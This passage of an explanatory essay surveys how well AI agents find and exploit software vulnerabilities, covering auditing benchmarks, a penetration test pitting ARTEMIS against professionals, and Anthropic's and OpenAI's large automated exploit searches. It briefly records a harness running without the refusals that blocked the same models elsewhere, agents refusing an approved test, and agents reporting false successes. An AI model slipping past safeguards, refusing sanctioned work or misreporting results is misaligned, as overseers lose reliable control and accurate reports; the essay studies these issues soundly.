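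In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) also don't tell agents what the flaw is. The agents have to find it, write an input that triggers it and then repair it. The benchmark's 920 past vulnerabilities come from 139 projects, and the median codebase has 613,227 lines, which is a realistic size for an audit. Agents were good at repairs but struggled to find and trigger the flaws. All of the flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents find missing permission checks.

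The original *CyberGym* project also included an open-ended search and reported 34 zero-days in popular software. This is good evidence that agents can find real, unknown flaws, but the search didn't measure recall.

### Business logic

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark built from 132 real flaws in permissions and other business rules. One comes from Graylog, a log management program that lets users create access tokens for their own accounts. The server checked whether a user was allowed to create tokens, but not whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could create a token for an administrator's account and use it to act as the administrator.

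The agent gets a running copy of the application and a user account, and in half the attempts it can also read the source code. It has 20 minutes and a $5 budget. Hidden instruments record whether it causes the forbidden effect, such as an ordinary user obtaining an administrator's token.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a success rate of 23.1% overall and 26.5% when it had the source code. Together, the six models tested triggered 63 of the 132 flaws. Yang and colleagues then took ten of the flaws that no model had triggered and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they added for this part, succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts. Across all the models, eight attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits, so lack of time was probably not the main obstacle. In the main test, the most common problem, found in 35% of failed attempts, was that the agent didn't work out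 who should be unable to do what.

The best agent on CWE-bench succeeded nearly three times as often as the best on AnonVul. The type of flaw is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even in CWE-bench's hardest category the best agents succeeded 58% of the time. CWE-bench's agents also used newer models, had three times as long and were given the threat model. The threat model may matter most, since it supplies some of what AnonVul's agents often failed to infer, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure.

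### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Unlike these benchmarks, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with individual experts, on a university's live computer network. The study was partly a response to the fact that real attackers were already using AI successfully, even though leading models scored around 50% or less on several tests. One of these was the detection task in *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 40 flaws from bug bounty programmes.

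The December 2025 study covered penetration testing of live systems, not source code review. Ten cybersecurity professionals each received $2,000, a student's account and four days of access to about 8,000 machines, with up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also tested six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate module checks the findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

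The ten professionals together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities that the researchers validated. Each person found between 3 and 13, and all of them found at least one critical flaw. Their individual totals add up to 69, so the average professional found about seven, or 14% of the 49.

| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
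| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The researchers who built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring formula, which combines technical difficulty with severity. The result doesn't depend heavily on that formula, because ARTEMIS was also second on severity alone, and third on difficulty and on the number of valid findings.

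ARTEMIS's submissions were wrong more often than the professionals'. The better version had 18% of its submissions judged invalid and the GPT-5 version 45%, compared with 3% of all the professionals' submissions. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

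Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS couldn't use graphical pages well, so it reported some minor misconfigurations there and moved on. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals could get into because their browsers wouldn't load the page. When the researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have had the skill to exploit them but not to have noticed them.

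Among the other agents, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck early, so all three finished with no findings.

Lin and colleagues compare a professional's cost of $60 an hour with $18 for ARTEMIS, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which ranked seventh. The version that ranked second cost $59 an hour.

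Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people are too few for a reliable statistical comparison. The agents used models from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

### Memory, missing flaws and refusals

Agents may do well on a test built from past vulnerabilities because they remember them. To measure this, Yang and colleagues restored the software names for 20 of AnonVul's flaws, and the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. For the file server Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. In 24% of the attempts with names visible, the agents drew on knowledge of the product's past vulnerabilities or typical flaws.

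Some of this help is legitimate, because a human auditor also knows the product's name and can study its history, as devansh did with Parse Server. Hiding the names may therefore underestimate how well a model would audit well-known software. If the names are shown, the scores are probably too high to predict how it would do on software that no model has seen.

EVMbench has the same problem, because about 36 of its 40 repositories predate August 2025 and models may have read the published audit reports in training. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 thefts that happened after every tested model's release. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it (65%). This is higher than its 47.5% on EVMbench, so memory is unlikely to fully explain the EVMbench score. But each case had a single flaw that a thief had already exploited, so these flaws may have been easier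 to find. The 95% interval is also wide, from 43% to 82%, because there were only 20 cases.

Reference lists can include flaws that aren't real. OpenZeppelin (2026), an audit firm that is developing its own AI tools, argues that at least four of the serious flaws listed in EVMbench can't be exploited. Removing those four would change Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 47.5% to 49.1% if the model had reported none of them, or to 45.7% if it had reported all four. Either change is small, but OpenZeppelin checked only part of the list.

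Real flaws missing from a list are harder to correct for. OpenAI doesn't have a reliable way to tell whether an agent's extra findings are false or are flaws that the human auditors missed. In an AnonVul test on Gitea, a program for hosting code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects and still failed, because none of them was the target. *DREA* (2026) uses a harsher benchmark, which counts a report of any flaw other than the repaired one in a repaired function as a false positive, even if the function has that flaw.

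Planted flaws largely avoid these problems, since the evaluator knows where they are and nobody has published a report about them. But they may look artificial. A missing permission check is easy to spot if every neighbouring function has the same check. A model might also remember the original version of a popular project and notice what has changed, so the test would again reward memory. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on CWE-bench's public and private tasks, but both sets have planted flaws, so the comparison can't show whether natural ones would be harder. Evaluators could test whether planted flaws look artificial by mixing them with natural ones and asking experts to tell them apart.

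Safety filters are a problem for tests that require an attack. Yang and colleagues have no score for GPT-6 Astra because the provider's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts. CWE-bench counts a refusal as a failure, so its scores reflect both what a model can do and what its maker allows. Refusals also depend on the harness, since ARTEMIS ran without refusals on the same models that refused in Claude Code and MAPTA. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when comparing products, because a client who gets a refusal has no audit. To measure capability, evaluators need to report refusals separately.

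### A direct test of auditing

A direct test would start with codebases that no model has seen, such as private software about to get its first audit. Some should already be in good condition, so that the test can detect false alarms. Several experts and several agents would audit each codebase independently. They would all get the same scope, business description and running copy of the software, and they could ask the owner questions.

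In a similar but smaller test, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 17 newly written capture-the-flag challenges to human teams and to agents (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*). The best agent's score would have put it second. Marking an audit would take much more work than marking these challenges.

The evaluators would pool all the findings and rewrite them in one format, so that the writing style doesn't reveal which came from a machine. Judges would try to reproduce each finding without knowing where it came from, and the owner would settle questions about intended behaviour. Everyone would have to agree on the threat model and the severity rules before the audits began, so that the results couldn't influence what counts as important.

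The evaluators then measure recall against the pooled list of important flaws. The list would still miss some flaws, though the overlap between reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many. It also favours whoever contributes the most findings. If one agent ran 50 times, its findings could fill the list and lower every expert's recall. The evaluators could prevent this by scoring each reviewer only against flaws that somebody else also found.

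Each finding would need a time stamp, so that the evaluators could plot recall against expert hours for people and against cost for agents. In an invented example, the averages might look like this:

| Expert hours | Expert recall | Agent cost | Agent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $50 | 15% |
| 40 | 30% | $500 | 35% |
| 80 | 45% | $5,000 | 40% |
| 120 | 50% | $50,000 | 40% |

If we interpolate between the rows, an agent finds as much for $500 as an expert does in about 53 hours. Spending $5,000 raises this to about 67 hours, and spending more adds nothing, while the expert goes on to find 50% of the flaws. These hours would be the closest thing to a time horizon for audits, though they measure the share of flaws found rather than the chance of completing a task.

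The comparison should also include the time spent checking findings. If the $500 run produced 100 findings and an engineer needed half an hour for each, checking them would take 50 hours, and the agent would have saved almost none of the 53 hours.

Such a test, with five codebases, four experts on each and 120 hours per expert, would take 2,400 hours of expert time and cost $144,000 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues use. Audit firms would probably charge much more. If each codebase had four important flaws, there would be only 20 in total, and a measured recall of 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Distinguishing a good agent from an average expert would probably take several times as many codebases.

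## Whether an audit is one long task or many short ones

The third premise of the 2025 argument is that an AI system can't complete a task longer than its time horizon unless a very good harness breaks the task into pieces. If an audit breaks up easily, its total length hardly matters, because an agent's time horizon only has to cover the longest piece that can't be divided further.

### For and against dividing an audit

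Many serious flaws are visible in a small piece of code. OpenVPN's reversed comparison was in a single line, and ElysiaJS's broken cookie check came from one variable that started with the wrong value. Suppose the file-sharing service from "Threat models and how to judge one" has 400 files, and an expert needs 15 minutes to check each one for flaws like these, or 100 hours in total. By the formula h/(h + t) from "What a time horizon measures and where it stands", an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a 100-hour task about 1% of the time, but a 15-minute task 80% of the time. A harness that starts 400 agents, one for each file, could therefore complete most of the checks with a model from early 2025.

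Short searches also avoid the memory problem that Cloudflare's agent had in long sessions.

This plan would miss flaws that don't show up in any one file. Suppose the upload code stores file names exactly as customers type them, and the support console displays them unchanged, because each programmer expected the other's code to clean them. A customer could then hide a small program in a file name, and it would run in the browser of any support worker who looked at the file. Each piece of code looks reasonable on its own. Checking every pair of files would catch the flaw, but 400 files make 79,800 pairs, and at 15 minutes a pair the job would take nearly 20,000 hours. Somebody has to understand the whole system well enough to know which parts affect each other, which files deserve attention, and what the provider promised its customers.

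This objection matters more when the harness gives each agent only one piece of the code. If every agent instead gets the whole codebase and a different place to start, one that starts in the support console can look up where the file names come from.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for unknown vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by having each agent focus on a different file. A model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. Anthropic then assigned files to agents, starting with the highest ratings, and gave each agent a paragraph asking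 it to find a vulnerability. Each agent could also read the rest of the source code and run the software. A final agent judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so a buyer would have had to pay for all thousand.

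To find this flaw, the agent had to connect three mistakes. When another computer reported which data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start. This omission was dangerous only in combination with a second mistake, in code that looked impossible to reach, and an error in how OpenBSD compared numbers that were very far apart. All three mistakes concerned one feature, so the agent could ignore most of the operating system.

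The commenter in 2025 thought that "amazing scaffolding" would be necessary, but Anthropic's harness consisted of little more than a ranked list of files, a short prompt and a second opinion. The model mattered more, as another Anthropic test showed. Models made one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets. Both models worked on the same entry points, so dividing the work into short tasks was not enough without a model capable of doing them well.

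### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran the largest divided search so far, on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code and runs in Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes the search as a fully automated pipeline for finding, testing and patching flaws. It looked for local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer takes full control of it. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains that such a flaw doesn't by itself let anyone into a machine from the internet.

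Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes the stages of the audit. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Triage agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours. Further agents tested the most promising flaws against machines with the standard protections switched on, and the system drafted a patch for each flaw that gave full control.

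| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing code | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines |
| Searching | 2,308 possible flaws |
| Reproducing | 1,724 flaws |
| Testing attacks | 1,169 attacks that gave full control |
| Removing duplicates | 948 distinct flaws |

The number of targets, 5,034, comes from Enter.co's *OpenAI*. Each target averages about 556 lines, or some 5,600 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window. If an expert needed an hour for each target, the search would take 5,034 hours, more than ten times the longest audit in "How long an audit takes". No published time horizon is close to that, so the total length of the work was clearly not the limit here.

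The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279 per distinct flaw. OpenAI compares this with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a single attack of this type, and values the 948 at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. That valuation is hard to take literally, because no contest would pay those prices 948 times. A smaller test gives a better comparison with other researchers. On an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for attacks on a hardened kernel, the pipeline produced 21 working attacks in 112 hours for $32,936. The programme had accepted 26 in 2026, though OpenAI's 21 had not gone through Google's acceptance process.

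Security researchers still review every attack, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sends anything to the kernel's maintainers. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days. An early run showed the need for this review, because 20 of the 200 successful attacks the agents claimed had taken control through a different unknown flaw from the one being tested. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check that each attack used the right flaw.

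All these figures are OpenAI's own, for a model it had not released, but they have some outside support. By the end of the ten days, developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws, were preparing patches for another 43, and were publicly discussing 299. If those groups don't overlap, other people knew of about 43% of the flaws. Outsiders will have to wait for the maintainers' verdicts on the rest.

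The run's recall is also unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in the 2.8 million lines or in the 93% of the kernel that the agents set aside. According to Enter.co, GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 flaws of the same type in an earlier run in July, for $513,690. The newer model found 5.7 times as many in October, on a budget 2.4 times as large. Some of those flaws may have been in new code, but the July run must have missed hundreds that were already there.

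The agents also had little threat modelling to do on Linux. An ordinary user should not be able to take control of the machine through any part of the kernel, so OpenAI could define one attacker and one goal for all 5,034 targets. The file-sharing service, by contrast, has different rules for customers, colleagues and support staff, and some of those rules appear only in a contract.

### How much the models knew beforehand

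Other tests of short searches left less of the auditor's job to the model. AISLE picked out the code around the FreeBSD bug before giving it to its eight models, all of which caught the bug. In APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998 describes pointing other models at it. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 mapped how data and function calls moved through the code, and the harness required agents to test their hypotheses by running the code. The developer knew where the flaw was, so the experiment tested how well a model can analyse the right code, not whether it would have opened that code unprompted.

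A search from 2025 falls somewhere in between. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel using OpenAI's o3, with no harness or tools. He had been auditing ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and chose which code the model should read, about 12,000 lines according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. The model had to find the flaw without being told about it, but an expert had already narrowed the kernel's 40 million lines to an amount it could read at once.

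| Test | Chosen beforehand | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE on FreeBSD | The code around a known flaw | Recognising the flaw |
| Heelan on ksmbd | About 12,000 lines | Finding a flaw in them |
| Carlini and colleagues on OpenBSD | The software | Ranking files, finding and testing flaws |
| OpenAI on Linux | The software, the attacker and the goal | Choosing code, finding and testing flaws, writing patches |
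| Semgrep on permission checks | One type of flaw | Working out who should have access and where a check is missing |

The models did badly only in Semgrep's test, where both Mythos and Claude Opus 5 missed most of the flaws even though they were looking for just one type. This may well be because a missing permission check is a flaw only if the user should not have had access, and the models had to work that out. The amount of code doesn't explain the result, since the kernel is far larger than an ordinary web application.

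Choosing where to look now seems to be a smaller obstacle than it was in 2025. A model chose which code to examine in both the OpenBSD and Linux searches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers from Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build an automated testing lab. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, and with limited further guidance the model made useful choices about which entry points to test and which leads to drop. The lab took less than a day to set up, and Trail of Bits estimates that doing so by hand would have taken at least several weeks. Another system in the programme extracts patterns from records of past vulnerabilities and searches other codebases for similar flaws, much as devansh did with Parse Server's incomplete permission checks.

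### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Once the work is in short pieces, a harness can also run each piece many times. If a single run finds a flaw with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. All of n independent runs miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Heelan tested models repeatedly on a flaw in ksmbd that he already knew about. Beebom reports that o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. With the first two success rates, the formula gives:

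| Runs | 8% success per run | 3% success per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 10 | 57% | 26% |
| 30 | 92% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 95% |

A model that misses a flaw in 92% of runs would be very likely to find it at least once in 30 runs, so a model with a low success rate per run can still be useful or dangerous.

False findings also accumulate. Suppose one run in four reports a flaw that doesn't exist. Going from 30 runs to 100 then adds only eight percentage points to the chance of finding the real flaw, but raises the number of false reports from seven or eight to 25. Some of these will be duplicates, but a person may still have to check the rest. If a program can check them, as it can with most crashes, the extra reports add very little work.

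The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a model has a 16% chance per run of finding each of half the flaws and no chance of finding the others. Its average is still 8%, but after 30 runs it has found about 50% of the flaws, not 92%, and further runs add almost nothing. Real models are probably somewhere between these cases. Cloudflare found that single runs tended to catch the simpler bugs, which suggests that success rates vary a lot from one flaw to another.

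Only runs on the right code count towards n. If a harness spreads 1,000 runs evenly over 500 files, each file gets two, and the chance of finding a flaw that a single run detects 8% of the time is 15%. If a model first narrows the search to the 50 most promising files, each gets 20 runs and the chance rises to 81%, as long as the flaw is in one of those files. If it isn't, the chance may fall to zero. OpenAI took this risk on a large scale when its agents discarded 93% of the kernel.

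A client may also want to know what it means when a search finds nothing. Suppose a file has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that each run has an 8% chance of finding. One run with no findings lowers the probability of a flaw only to 48%. Thirty runs with no findings lower it to about 8%. An attacker can move on to another file after one run, but an auditor who wants to tell a client that the code is sound has to do the other 29.

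### Flaws that resist division

Business rules and permissions are the hardest part of an audit to split into short tasks. On AnonVul, the benchmark of flaws in these areas, the agents' most common problem was failing to work out which actions each user should be barred from.

Yet a flaw of this kind often involves very little code. Anyone who knew that Graylog's ordinary users may create access tokens only for themselves could spot the missing check in the function that creates the tokens. Anthropic's experiment with known logic bugs suggests that this is common, since the agent found nearly all of them once the researchers stated the rule the code broke.

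An audit of business software might therefore divide into one connected task and many short ones. An agent would first study the whole application and write down its rules, perhaps with the owner's help. If the file-sharing service has 30 rules and 50 entry points, other agents could then make 1,500 short checks, one for each combination. OpenAI designed Aardvark to work in roughly this order.

The connected task still has to fit within the time horizon. Its length is uncertain because nobody has timed it separately on a range of codebases. Munshi and colleagues' experts spent 25 hours on each cloud system, which is an upper limit for systems of that size. By the same formula as before, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 25-hour task about 39% of the time. Writing down the rules also takes judgement, which lowers the odds of success. But the task is much shorter than the median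 audit of 120 hours, so it is a weaker obstacle than was assumed in the 2025 argument.

An error in the connected task can spoil all the short ones. If the agent writes down that support staff may open any file, the later agents will accept the code that lets them do so. Running the checks a hundred times won't help, because every run starts from the same wrong rule, so p in the formula is zero for that flaw. A harness could have several models write the rules independently and then compare them, though they might all infer the same wrong rule from the same code. If the correct rule is only in the contract with the law firms, the agents won't find it in the code, however the code is divided.

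Flaws that arise between components are harder to assess, because none of the benchmarks described so far separates them from other flaws. Agents can follow a connection once they suspect it, and Mythos Preview's completion of 32-step network attacks shows that a recent model can use information it learned many steps earlier. In those attacks, however, the agent knew that a route existed. To see how many flaws are missed when an audit is divided, researchers could plant some flaws visible in one file and others that depend on two distant files, then compare recall for each kind under the same harness.

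### Whether security is a special case

Searching for vulnerabilities probably suits language models better than most long work does, because a search can fail hundreds of times and still be worthwhile if it succeeds once, while a single serious mistake can ruin a program that someone is writing. The results are also often easy to check. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors as the software runs, and when Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all of them proved to be real. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that within the next few years frontier models will be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a software project contains.

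A sceptic can reply that the companies chose tasks that favoured their models. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify and their team had experience with them. Such errors can be a small part of what an auditor needs to find, as they were in Unit 42's search. Stenberg's experience with curl also left him sceptical of the claims made about Mythos, though not of AI tools in general.

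Large counts can also include many flaws that matter little. TechSpot notes that the vast majority of catalogued Linux kernel vulnerabilities are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. The reports still take up maintainers' time, and in May 2026 Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that the kernel's private security mailing list had become almost impossible to manage. OpenAI's 948 flaws are stronger evidence than a raw count because each came with a working attack on a normally protected system.

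Carlini and colleagues didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find vulnerabilities. They attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, models may also get better at inferring what software is supposed to do, since that too requires reading code and reasoning about it. But progress on memory errors can't confirm this, because finding them almost never required the model to work out who should be allowed to do what.
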